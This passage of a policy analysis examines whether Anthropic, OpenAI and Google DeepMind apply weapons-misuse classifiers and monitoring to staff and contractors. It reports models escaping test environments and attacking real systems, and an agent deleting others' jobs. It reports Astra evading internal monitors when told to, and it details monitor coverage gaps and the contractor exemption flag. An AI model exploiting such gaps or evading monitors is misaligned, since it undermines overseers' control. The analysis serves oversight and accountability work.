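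The order of these thresholds is odd if the concern is insider misuse. A model becomes useful to a would-be poisoner when it can provide enough knowledge of chemistry, which may be years before it can replace a research department. By placing insiders in the later row, Anthropic implies that the main danger at the earlier stage comes from customers, thieves and jailbreaks. That follows from the argument about small numbers, since a few thousand people whom a company has hired and can identify should include fewer would-be attackers than millions of anonymous customers. The argument weakens as a company grows, and weakens much more if contractors screened by another firm also have internal access.

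Anthropic aims for an "eyes on everything" state in its internal AI development. It would keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for, among other things, worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. The details are in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of what the company describes as public goals, not hard commitments. The "eyes on everything" goal covers work that goes into building AI, and it is not clear that it covers an office worker's chat with a model.

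Version 3 strengthened the policy by requiring Anthropic either to keep its practice in line with the safeguards described in its Risk Reports or to track and report noteworthy changes. This matters for staff use because if Anthropic stopped screening internal traffic for bioweapons misuse, for example, a later report should disclose it. A safeguard's description in these reports is therefore stronger evidence than the same description from a company without such a rule. Anthropic also commits to showing the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, and lightly redacted ones to all staff with regular clearance. These employees are well placed to notice false statements about their own tools, and they can report breaches of the policy anonymously.

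The rule on which models a report must cover is less helpful. Reports must cover every publicly deployed model, but they must cover a model that Anthropic uses only internally only if it could pose risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research that significantly exceed those in earlier reports. Greater ability to help with chemical or biological weapons does not trigger this requirement, although for a model on public sale it is one of the grounds on which the company must publish an extra analysis between reports. Anthropic could therefore keep a model in-house that was much better at weapons design but no better at research, and the policy would not oblige it to describe the safeguards on that model. This may be unlikely, since abilities tend to rise together, and the company can include a model voluntarily.

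As with its commitments on security audits, Anthropic may have put duties about internal use in a separate compliance document.

### Controls under construction in August 2026

Anthropic discussed employees' use again in a post on 31 August 2026, after several incidents in which its models broke into or interfered with real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking. Anthropic wrote that it was building controls on its "internal inference" to stop employees from accidentally running less protected agents. Inference means running a trained model to get output, so controls there could in principle catch every request, whichever tool an employee used.

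That would be the best place for such a control, because it would close the gap between one internal tool and another. The commitment is narrow. It covers employees who run agents, but does not clearly include contractors or employees' ordinary chats. The word "accidentally" also excludes people who weaken the protections on purpose or with permission. The main protection is a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape its test environment, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic described the control as unfinished and, as would be expected at that stage, gave no completion date or test results.

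Anthropic had asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to follow a set of practices, and it added in the post that "we are adhering to them internally as well". By default, the tests must run in a sealed environment with no internet access. Testers must check that the environment is sealed before each evaluation, tell the model explicitly what it may and may not touch, and monitor the run live so that they can stop it.

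Here Anthropic says it currently holds its own staff to the rules it sets for outsiders, and it gives enough detail for someone to check. Those outsiders are professional testers, however, not customers. The practices make it safer to run a model without its hacking safeguards by containing the model, but they would not stop a tester from reading and keeping a dangerous answer.

The post also describes protections on everyday internal work. The most autonomous agents run either in a sealed environment or behind classifiers that check their actions, and software reviews changes to the company's infrastructure code before they take effect. Like the new controls, these protections mainly supervise agents, and employees are mentioned as people who might misconfigure an agent.

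Anthropic promised to write more about its security work in its next Risk Report. The policy requires a report every three to six months, and the last one came out on 14 August, so the next is due by mid-February 2027.

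## How Anthropic's internal-use exemption reached 50,000 contractors

From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons blocked nothing on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic disclosed the lapse in its August 2026 Risk Report. The company had reviewed the conversations and found no clear misuse, but it raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February.

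### An exemption nobody had to ask for

The cause was a flag on incoming traffic that changes how Anthropic's systems handle it. Anthropic meant the flag for internal use only, but the contractors' traffic carried it too. According to The Next Web, the flag stopped the classifiers from blocking and switched off the logging. Anthropic wrote that flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms". The lapse began the month Anthropic first deployed models with these classifiers, so the safeguard had never worked on the platforms.

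The vast majority of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with a model, which is what someone looking for help with a weapon would want. Anthropic left vetting to outside vendors, many of which "did not have screening processes capable of stopping even CB-1 threat actors". CB-1 is Anthropic's label for the threat from chemical and biological weapons of a known type. Anthropic worries mainly about people with few resources in this category, since a well-resourced group could probably make such weapons anyway. In a footnote, Anthropic added that before April 2026 a threat actor could probably have got a job at one of its vendors. A job as a red-teamer, who attacks a model's defences to find weak points, would have been enough.

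The flag exempted contractors without the manual vetting that Anthropic had described in public, and whether or not their work required it. Excluding government users, the contractors outnumbered the exemptions in Anthropic's February figures by nearly five to one.

In a separate incident on the same platforms, a few contractors used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could access Mythos Preview without its blocking classifiers for biology. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 and ended the access within 90 minutes.

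### What the review found

Anthropic had no recorded flags, so it ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that a person had sent in the affected period, with a prompt to flag harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web reports where these transcripts came from and how many of them staff then read.

| Origin of the flagged transcripts | Flagged | Read by staff |
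|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, on the same infrastructure | 757 | None reported |
| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 | 92 |

The readers found no clearly concerning misuse, but they found a handful of potentially dual-use conversations, where the same information could help with legitimate research or with a weapon.

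The strongest part of the review is its handling of the 62 transcripts that contained dangerous biology the person's assignment did not explain. Staff read every one, so Anthropic would probably have found out if a contractor with an ordinary rating job had spent weeks openly asking how to grow and spread a pathogen.

The review had much less chance of catching a malicious red-teamer. An honest red-teamer's transcript also consists of determined attempts to get help with a weapon, so a reviewer might have mistaken real misuse for someone doing their job. Anthropic says in a footnote that this is the job a threat actor could have used. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts in that group. If just one of the 378 had been real misuse, a random sample of 30 would have missed it 92 per cent of the time. Even if 34 had been, the sample would have missed them all about one time in 20.

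The review also depended on Sonnet 5, since staff read only the transcripts it flagged. Anthropic could estimate how many transcripts the model missed by checking what share of the known red-teaming conversations about biological weapons it flagged. Neither The Next Web nor the security blog rud.is, in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reports that share. If Sonnet 5 judged only what people typed, it would also have had trouble detecting harmless-looking questions that drew out dangerous answers.

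Someone could also have spread a project over many conversations, none of them alarming alone, and a review that scores each transcript separately could miss it. According to rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch weapons work spread out in this way.

The 1,197 flags count transcripts, while the 133 million figure counts exchanges, and one transcript can contain many exchanges. Outsiders therefore cannot work out the rate of flagged transcripts without knowing the total number of transcripts. Dividing flags by exchanges gives about nine in a million, but if the average transcript had ten exchanges, there would be 13.3 million transcripts and the rate would be 90 in a million. Even the true rate would measure how often Sonnet 5 raised a flag, not how often conversations were dangerous, and most of its flags were on Anthropic's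 own teams and on people whose task was to ask dangerous questions.

### Why it lasted eleven months

The loss of logging was probably the main thing that hid the loss of blocking. Red-teamers on the platforms were asking for dangerous material. If the system had kept recording flags, it would have listed requests that the classifiers caught but nothing blocked, and someone looking at that list would have seen the fault. With both functions off, the platforms produced no flags, just as if nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

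Anthropic's tests did not cover the platforms either. Its February report described uniformity tests, which check that safeguards work the same way in different places, on three customer-facing environments. The feedback platforms are not customer-facing, so those tests could pass every time while the classifiers had no effect on the contractors' use.

This happened because Anthropic misjudged where the danger lay. It has since written that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The contractors seem to have missed the checks on both customers and employees. Anthropic's systems treated them as internal and so did not apply the classifiers used for customers, but the contractors had not gone through Anthropic's hiring process either.

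A single dangerous test request from an ordinary contractor account, sent to check whether the classifier was running, could have exposed the gap in minutes. In a sense the red-teamers were sending such requests for months. Perhaps they and the people who read their results attributed each success to weak refusal training, since an answer looks the same from the outside whether the classifier was missing or a jailbreak got past a working one. Mowshowitz thought the length of the lapse was as troubling as the mistake itself, because such errors often last so long and affect so much traffic.

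### The corrected rating

In February Anthropic rated the risk in this area as very low, but it now says the risk at that time was low. According to rud.is, the correction applies to the category for non-novel chemical and biological weapons. In the same report, Anthropic also raised its rating for misalignment, the danger that a model itself acts against what people intend, from very low to low. Axios and most other outlets led with that change, which is easy to confuse with the correction. Anthropic made it because of cybersecurity incidents unrelated to the contractors.

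It is unclear how large the change from "very low" to "low" is because, as Mowshowitz notes, there doesn't seem to be a strict boundary between them. Still, it is unusual for a company to tell readers that a safety rating it published six months earlier was too favourable and that its assessment had overlooked about 50,000 people.

Yet Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, because the review found no clearly concerning misuse and most of the conversations were short. Anthropic believes that meaningful help with a biological weapon takes sustained and repeated use over weeks.

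Short conversations are weaker evidence than they appear because one person can have many of them. According to the published figures, the average contractor had about 2,660 exchanges, or roughly 240 a month. Some probably had a few dozen and others many thousands. Many contractors evidently used the models over long periods, and one of them could have gotten sustained help across many short conversations.

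Mowshowitz doubts that an attacker would need sustained help. He agrees that longer use is probably riskier, but he thinks of a weapons project as a series of bottlenecks. Someone who has got past all but one might get past the last with a single good answer. That is plausible, though few people can be in that position, and most of them would have other ways to solve the last problem.

Anthropic's conclusion about actual harm is still probably right, mainly because so few people want to make such a weapon and those who do face many other obstacles. If one person in a million would try, a group of 50,000 would have about a 5 per cent chance of including such a person. The true chance could be higher, because the contractors were not a random sample of the public, and someone who knew the job came with this access could have applied for that reason.

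The lower confidence comes more from what the lapse revealed about Anthropic's knowledge of its own systems than from what the contractors did. The company wrote that the discovery pointed to "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". This is a reasonable inference, because Anthropic had believed that its safeguards covered everyone they needed to, and for eleven months nothing had indicated otherwise. It now has less reason to trust the same belief about other systems that it has not tested directly. Mowshowitz thinks this is the right thing to worry about. If someone told him that they had got around the classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had used a route with no classifier on it, without needing a jailbreak.

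Anthropic says it publishes such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. By mid-August no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, according to The Next Web. This is weak evidence that rivals have no such gaps, since a developer that has never looked has nothing to report. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is part of the company's governance, had not requested an outside review of the company's risk reports either, although Anthropic authorised it to do so in April 2026.

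### What it suggests about employees' traffic

Anthropic created the flag for internal use, so the case also offers a rare clue to how its systems treat employees. If the flag had the same effect on internal traffic, employees' requests that carried it also reached the models with no classifier to block them and no record of what one would have caught. This is an inference, but the 757 transcripts from Anthropic's own teams support it. At least some staff used the same infrastructure, where the classifiers blocked nothing, to have conversations that a later screening rated as high risk. The most likely explanation is safety testing, which requires such conversations.

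It is much harder to infer how much other staff traffic carried the flag. Engineers may have applied it by default to every internal tool, in which case most employees could have been working without blocking classifiers, or they may have added it only for certain kinds of work, so that it affected a small group. The flag's purpose is consistent with both possibilities. The end of the lapse in April doesn't show which is true, because Anthropic could put contractors behind the classifiers without changing anything for employees.

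The case also weakens the argument that insiders are too few to pose much risk. For these eleven months, Anthropic's systems classified about 50,000 people as insiders, though the company had not vetted them.

Anthropic may also catch dangerous staff use in other ways. It said in February that it screened much of its internal traffic for misuse. That screening may not rely on the records that the flag switched off. The software that looks for misbehaviour by the models is less likely to help. According to rud.is, by August one of its two monitors read 25 per cent of the potentially consequential actions by common coding agents, 0.2 per cent of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use, and still only about 0.02 per cent of the rest, though not consistently. Mowshowitz adds that the monitoring did not cover some non-coding use, although Anthropic logged most of it.

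An employee's plain conversation about a pathogen would fall into the category with the least coverage. The average contractor had 2,660 exchanges. If someone had that many, all in this category, and the software picked 0.02 per cent at random, there would be a 59 per cent chance that it read none of them.

Exempt agents could also be misused without bad intent from any employee. An outsider could hide instructions in a web page that such an agent reads and direct it to work on a weapon, a technique called prompt injection. Anthropic considers it extremely unlikely that this would provide serious help with a biological weapon. According to rud.is, Anthropic's most interesting argument is that criminals already have a strong financial motive to hijack agents for free computing, which should be easier, yet no large operation of that kind is known to have succeeded. This is decent evidence against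 large-scale hijacking, but weaker evidence against one careful attack on one exempt agent.

When classifiers are off, a company can still use stored transcripts to check what happened. Anthropic could review the contractors' conversations because it had kept them. It could not do the same for the employee whose unmonitored agents deleted other people's jobs on a sensitive cluster. Anthropic believes the agent responsible meant to delete only its own jobs, but as rud.is points out, the company has no monitoring record to confirm this. In August, its retrospective monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on its most sensitive clusters.

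## What OpenAI has said about safeguards on internal use

OpenAI has published a good deal about how it monitors its models inside the company, but nearly all of it concerns models that act without permission, not employees who misuse them. Neither of its two safety frameworks clearly requires that employees be subject to the same safeguards that stop customers from getting help with a weapon. In November 2026, the company mentioned misuse by people when it described its internal controls, but it didn't specify whether it meant its own staff.

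### What a High rating means for an employee

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) is the company's voluntary policy on severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing risk, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" when it creates a new kind of risk, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen.

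The thresholds also determine when OpenAI must have safeguards ready. A High model needs them before OpenAI deploys it, while a Critical model also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

Whether the general rule covers staff use depends largely on whether "deploy" includes making a model available inside the company. OpenAI's examples of covered deployments include "significant agents deployed only internally", if they substantially advance the frontier, so the rule seems to apply to at least some internal use. But the framework's guidelines for each capability are narrower.

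| Capability rated High | Safeguards against misuse | Safeguards against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Before external deployment | None listed |
| Cybersecurity | For external deployment | For large-scale internal deployment |
| AI self-improvement | None listed | None listed |

All three also require security controls, which mainly protect the model and the company's systems.

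Suppose OpenAI gives its staff a model rated High for biology six weeks before launch. Under these guidelines, OpenAI must have security controls in place while it develops the model, but it doesn't need misuse safeguards until launch. An employee could spend those six weeks asking about pathogens with no classifier screening the requests, and OpenAI would still have followed the guidelines. Even after launch, the guidelines don't require OpenAI to apply the misuse safeguards to employees' requests.

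The guidelines probably reflect OpenAI's intent better than the general rule does, because they are more specific. The framework also has a section headed "Increasing safeguards before internal use and further development", which deals only with Critical models. If OpenAI had wanted extra safeguards on internal use of High models, that section would have been the natural place to require them.

Even if the general rule covers staff, OpenAI could comply without classifiers. An appendix lists three arguments a developer might make about malicious users: that they can't get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will stop or catch them in time, or that the people with access can be trusted. OpenAI needs only one of these for each plausible route to harm, so for employees it could rely on trust alone. The appendix's examples of trust are customer relationships and identity checks,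 but the argument applies to staff at least as well. Anthropic's 2025 policy similarly accepted other controls in place of classifiers for trusted users.

The only safeguards that the guidelines require specifically for internal deployment concern misalignment. OpenAI reasons that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring, and so weaken its control over every other risk. OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale" internal deployment, so a model used by one research team might not qualify.

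*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomed the new attention to misalignment during internal deployment but found the proposed safeguards inadequate. It concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI generally didn't state how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked. It also objected, slightly too strongly, that only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. Under a separate heading on long-range autonomy, OpenAI lists a potential response, which is a report on misalignment safeguards for models rated High or Critical in any category. Neither that report nor the cybersecurity rule would address an employee's misuse of an aligned model.

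The self-improvement row requires only security controls, which makes it the strangest row for staff use. A model rated High there has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, so its main users would be inside the company.

### Malicious insiders and the Critical threshold

Employees first appear as a possible threat in the section on Critical models, where OpenAI writes that its approach will need to be "robust to both malicious actors (either internal or external)" and misaligned models. This plainly acknowledges the risk of insider misuse, but OpenAI had yet to work out the approach. It had no Critical models at the time and expected to update the framework before it had one. Until it had specified adequate safeguards, it would halt further development of any model that reached the Critical threshold.

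A model reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI published its updated framework. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities in Astra, a model it was preparing for release. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI had still not revised the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a Critical rating for cybersecurity.

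OpenAI didn't break a firm commitment, since it had written only that it "expected" to update the framework first. But it had a Critical model in use before it had published rules on how to guard such a model against its own staff. The April 2025 version still appears to be in force, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, uses the same High and Critical thresholds.

OpenAI also rates each capability separately. It rated GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol Critical for cybersecurity but only High for biological and chemical capabilities. The stricter Critical rule, which refers to internal actors, therefore applies to the risk that an employee uses either model for hacking. The High rule, which ties misuse safeguards to external deployment, still applies to an employee who asks about pathogens.

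### The scope of the Frontier Governance Framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it complies with California's law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. Its promises should therefore carry more weight than voluntary ones. It also sets a lower threshold for harm, since its definition of systemic risk includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If an employee misused a model to kill 60 people with a chemical weapon, the attack would count as a catastrophe under this framework but not as "severe harm" under the other framework.

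OpenAI applies the processes to covered models that it has released outside the company "and in some cases internally". Internally, they address only the risks that come from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", which most naturally refers to a model evading the people and software meant to control it. An employee who asks an unreleased model how to grow a pathogen and gets an answer has not circumvented anything if there was no safeguard to stop the question. OpenAI's statement therefore does not cover ordinary misuse by staff of models that only staff can use.

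The phrase might stretch to cover an employee who disables a monitor, because OpenAI doesn't specify who has to do the circumventing. But the employee in the example doesn't need to disable one. OpenAI also doesn't say which cases it means by "some cases".

The sentence distinguishes models by whether they have been released, not by how they are used, so an assessment of a released model's risks could include misuse by anyone, including employees. On this reading, OpenAI would have to consider what a malicious employee could do with GPT-6.2 Sol, but not with an internal prototype that was better at designing weapons. It is unclear whether a reduced-refusal version of a released model would count as released.

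In a later passage, OpenAI says that if the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable, it may approve the model for further work and, where relevant, for use by its own staff, and may also deploy it. This suggests that, at least in some cases, someone at OpenAI makes a decision before staff get a model. The company writes down why it considers the risk acceptable, with advice from its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders who review the most capable models.

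But a model could pass this test even if no classifier covered staff use. OpenAI considers a model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards, so it could reasonably find the risk acceptable when a few thousand employees use the model but not when hundreds of millions of customers do.

If the risk is too high, OpenAI does not "deploy" the model until it has added safeguards. But the approval passage lists internal use separately from deployment, so the wording doesn't strictly rule out letting staff use a model that is too dangerous to release. OpenAI probably didn't mean to allow this for every kind of risk, but it would be sensible to clarify the wording.

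The framework does mention insider threats under security, where it lists screening, training and monitoring for anomalous activity. The document is also not a full account of what OpenAI does. When announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for its approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law. The narrow scope sentence shows what OpenAI has committed to in its compliance document, but it is only weak evidence about whether OpenAI has classifiers on staff use.

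### Monitoring after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI's most detailed statements about internal safeguards followed incidents in which its models misbehaved. In a 2026 post on models that work alone for long periods, OpenAI said it paused the internal deployment of a new model because of such incidents, then built a monitor that follows everything the model does in a session and can pause the work. According to the same post, the monitor alerts the user, who can let the model continue if the alarm was false. This arrangement suits an honest employee supervising an unreliable model, but it offers little protection against a dishonest employee, who would receive the alert.

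After OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and exploited Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, the company re-examined how much of its internal use it was monitoring. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that its earlier monitoring had not applied to all the training and other model runs that used tools. Coverage had seemed almost complete because Blockchain News, in an article on the earlier model GPT-5.4, reported that OpenAI's monitoring of its agents covered more than 99.9 per cent of traffic and missed only a small share from custom or local setups.

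The two statements are compatible if the first counted only coding agents' traffic and the second also included research and training. The 99.9 per cent figure is also weaker evidence about insiders than it seems, because an employee who wanted to avoid the monitor could choose one of the local setups that it missed.

In the new system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each token, roughly a word or part of one, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These examine the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The monitoring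 uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

OpenAI requires monitoring when it trains or evaluates models at least as capable as Sol, the model below Astra, if the work involves tools. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools, including in everyday work.

Such a system might well catch an employee who used Astra to break into another company, because it examines what the model does, and the record would look much the same whether the break-in was the employee's idea or the model's. It is much less suited to catching an employee who wants help with a biological weapon. That person needs only text, and the requirement doesn't cover conversations without tools. Even if the system flagged the conversation, the employee would already have read the answer.

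A determined employee might also be able to use the model to evade the monitor. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI presents this as a warning about misaligned models, and notes that Astra was less likely overall than its predecessor to break security and safety restrictions. But a malicious insider would also tell the model to evade the monitors, so its good behaviour without such instructions offers little reassurance about that threat. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests.

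### What the system cards add

The GPT-6 Astra card has a short section on internal deployment that contains OpenAI's firmest statement on the subject. OpenAI writes that the Preparedness Framework "requires safeguards even for internal deployment" because of Astra's hacking ability and autonomy. The safeguards it lists are encryption and tighter access to saved versions of the model, monitoring for misalignment, alignment tests that the model had to pass before internal use, and a period of restricted use before more staff could use it as a coding agent. OpenAI paused work that did not comply.

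These are real restrictions on staff. OpenAI first built its misalignment monitoring for internal use, then added a version for customers when it released Astra. But the section doesn't describe a classifier that stops employees from getting dangerous information.

Elsewhere, the card lists classifiers among the "additional safeguards in production" that make the model harder to jailbreak. "Production" normally means the live service for customers. The same classifiers may well apply to employees who use the ordinary ChatGPT app, but the phrase does not show that they apply to internal tools.

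OpenAI's later posts still focus on the models. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes layers of monitoring for misalignment and unauthorised behaviour by agents. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, has separate headings for internal and external deployment. The internal section calls for testing alignment and monitoring behaviour closely, and only the external section mentions misuse. This division matches the one in the 2025 framework, though headings are a crude guide to a company's practice. By the time of the November post, the monitoring had expanded to cover most internal and external uses, including all internal uses with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

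OpenAI comes closest to addressing misuse by staff in the GPT-6.2 card. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the company reports that it has strengthened its "internal safety and security posture" against risks from "malicious misuse by human actors" as well as from misaligned models. The human actors could be outsiders who break into OpenAI's systems rather than employees. OpenAI also doesn't identify the new measures in that sentence.

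Mowshowitz's one-line summary of the card's section on internal deployment is that OpenAI uses controls on internal use similar to those on external use. If these controls include the biological classifiers at the same settings, most employees could be in the same position as customers. But misalignment monitoring alone would also fit the description, since OpenAI uses similar monitoring systems for both groups.

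### Reduced-refusal versions and exemptions

OpenAI also has versions of its models with fewer safeguards than customers get. Its Preparedness Framework calls for testing dangerous capabilities on a version that hardly ever refuses, which may have to be a separate variant. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave one such variant to SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), this "railfree" variant had no biological safeguards, either in the model or in the system around it. Another variant kept its refusal training but had its biological classifiers switched off.

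SecureBio's tests show why it matters which safeguards apply to staff before release. SecureBio gained access on 26 October and tested how variants of the model responded to requests for help with evading biological screening. An early variant with the classifiers off rarely refused, while variants with all the production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the low refusal rate, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request on the test.

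So for a time, the refusal training in a model weeks from release did very little against this kind of request. If employees were using that version through a tool without classifiers, which SecureBio's report doesn't establish, they could probably have gotten answers that no customer could. The report shows that refusal training alone can be a poor substitute for classifiers on a version that is still changing.

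OpenAI has described exemptions for customers more clearly than exemptions for staff. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, it blocked the model from creating exploits, which are programs that take advantage of security flaws, but planned to let trusted users in a programme called Daybreak do more complex work, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. In its statements on internal monitoring and deployment, OpenAI gives no comparable detail about which employees can use a model without its biological classifiers, who approves this or when the permission ends.

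### The best and worst readings

OpenAI's statements are consistent with two very different pictures of what happens inside the company.

| Question | Most favourable reading | Least favourable reading |
|---|---|---|
| Which safeguards? | Classifiers and monitoring similar to those for customers | Monitoring of agents and security controls, with nothing to block a dangerous answer |
| Which models? | All frontier models, with extra controls on the strongest | Misuse safeguards only on released models |
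| Which people? | Everyone, including contractors, because the controls follow the model's traffic | Only outsiders, because OpenAI trusts the staff it has screened |
| Which tools or routes? | All internal use with tools and most conversations | Use with tools, but few or no conversations |
| What exemptions? | Reduced-refusal versions for a few testers | Any number of staff, with no fixed approval process |
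| What evidence? | Tests of the monitors and audits of internal traffic | No test of whether a classifier stops an employee |

The favourable reading is more likely for agents that use tools. OpenAI has made specific, dated statements about coverage and admitted that its earlier monitoring had gaps. It also has evidence that the monitors have some effect, from testing them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, auditing current internal traffic and having red-teamers try to defeat them. These tests concern misaligned models, but some of the results should also apply to an employee who directs an agent to steal data.

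For biological weapons, the published wording better fits the less favourable reading. The 2025 framework ties misuse safeguards to external deployment, the governance framework covers unreleased models only for circumvention of oversight, and the main internal monitoring commitment covers only use with tools. The sentence about human actors in the GPT-6.2 card is the best evidence for the more favourable reading, but it is too vague to outweigh the rest. OpenAI may still have classifiers on its internal tools. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) record companies' answers to direct questions about internal deployment, but the later system cards and posts are better evidence of practice in late 2026.

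OpenAI does keep records that could help it detect misuse afterwards. It tested Astra in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks from Codex, its coding agent, so it stores at least some of what staff do with its models. It is harder to tell whether OpenAI stores ordinary conversations for as long, or screens them for questions about weapons. Most of the contractors in Anthropic's lapse could hold ordinary conversations, which a rule about use with tools would not have covered.

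## Google DeepMind's position that background checks and access limits are enough for staff

Google does not require the misuse safeguards on its released models to cover its own employees. Its policy on severe risks from Google DeepMind's Gemini models is the *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026). Under this policy, a model capable enough to be seriously misused needs safeguards that reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but this is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For misuse by staff, Google relies on what it calls baseline controls, and its two examples are background checks and access restrictions.

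### The external-only rule

The rule applies once a model reaches one of two kinds of threshold. At a Critical Capability Level, the model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards. At a Tracked Capability Level, which Google introduced in version 3.1, the possible harm is significant but not severe. The misuse thresholds cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, and large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs. Only the weapons category has a tracked level as well as a critical one.

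Before Google releases a model that has reached a misuse threshold, its staff develop safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification. They test these and assess the remaining risk, considering how many people will have access and whether a rival's model offers the same help with weaker protection. For a critical level, they also write a safety case, a structured argument that the risk is low enough. An internal body then decides whether to approve the release. Google doesn't require any of these steps before it gives the same model to its employees.

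The exclusion doesn't extend to security, so Google still has to protect the model's weights from theft, whoever is using the model. The released version's refusal training also applies when employees use that version.

After describing its release process, Google says that insider misuse at these thresholds is currently "effectively addressed by our baseline controls" and that it needs no additional measures "at this stage". This assessment covers models that have already reached the thresholds, including any that could help an outsider kill a large number of people, so Google isn't arguing that its models are too weak to be dangerous.

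Google also writes that it monitors "for potential future risks related to insider misuse". This commits Google to watching for changes in the risk, but not to monitoring what employees ask its models. The framework doesn't include the assessment itself, so readers can't see how many people it covered or whether anyone tested the controls.

Google's explicit exclusion is easier to assess than a broad assurance because critics can directly examine whether background checks and access limits are enough. Readers have to piece together Anthropic's and OpenAI's positions from scattered passages.

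However, Google notes that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures than the framework specifies. Its employees may therefore be subject to the same classifiers as customers, although Google hasn't promised this.

### What counts as a high-risk internal deployment

Google's rule for staff use is stricter when the danger comes from a model's ability to do AI research or escape human control. The table shows when Google requires a review of the remaining risk before deploying a model.

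| Threshold the model has reached | Release outside Google | Ordinary staff use | High-risk staff use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Review | No review | No review |
| AI research or misalignment | Review | No review | Review |

A model reaches the first AI research threshold when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost. The misalignment threshold is lower. A model reaches it when it understands its situation well enough, and is stealthy enough, that Google can't rule out that it could significantly undermine human control. Google then reassesses the risk periodically, including from high-risk internal deployments. If the risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as software that monitors the model's written reasoning.

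According to the glossary, an internal deployment is high-risk if staff will use the model for work that has "the potential to enable severe threat scenarios". Google's examples are building internal security infrastructure and automating AI research. In both, the main worry is what the model might do with the job it is given.

An employee's conversation about growing a pathogen fits the general wording of the high-risk definition, though not its examples. But the misuse rule excludes all internal deployments, whether or not Google would call them high-risk. Google could give a team a reduced-refusal model that had reached the weapons threshold, classify the deployment as high-risk, and still not have to review whether someone on the team might misuse the model.

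There is a partial exception if the model has also reached an AI research threshold. The review of a high-risk deployment can then take misuse into account, since Google lists measures against large-scale misuse among the possible safeguards. But the model's ability to do AI research triggers that review, not its knowledge of weapons.

Google explains in a footnote that the two rules differ because different deployments could lead to severe harm. A misaligned model that is automating research could do damage without anyone outside the company ever using it, while a weapon requires a person who wants to build one, and far more such people are outside Google than inside it. But this explanation justifies leaving staff out only if the risk from insiders is small.

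Under Google's framework, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk of a high-risk deployment is acceptable. The framework doesn't specify who decides whether a deployment is high-risk. It could be a central committee or the manager who wants to use the model, and if that manager considers the use ordinary, the review doesn't happen.

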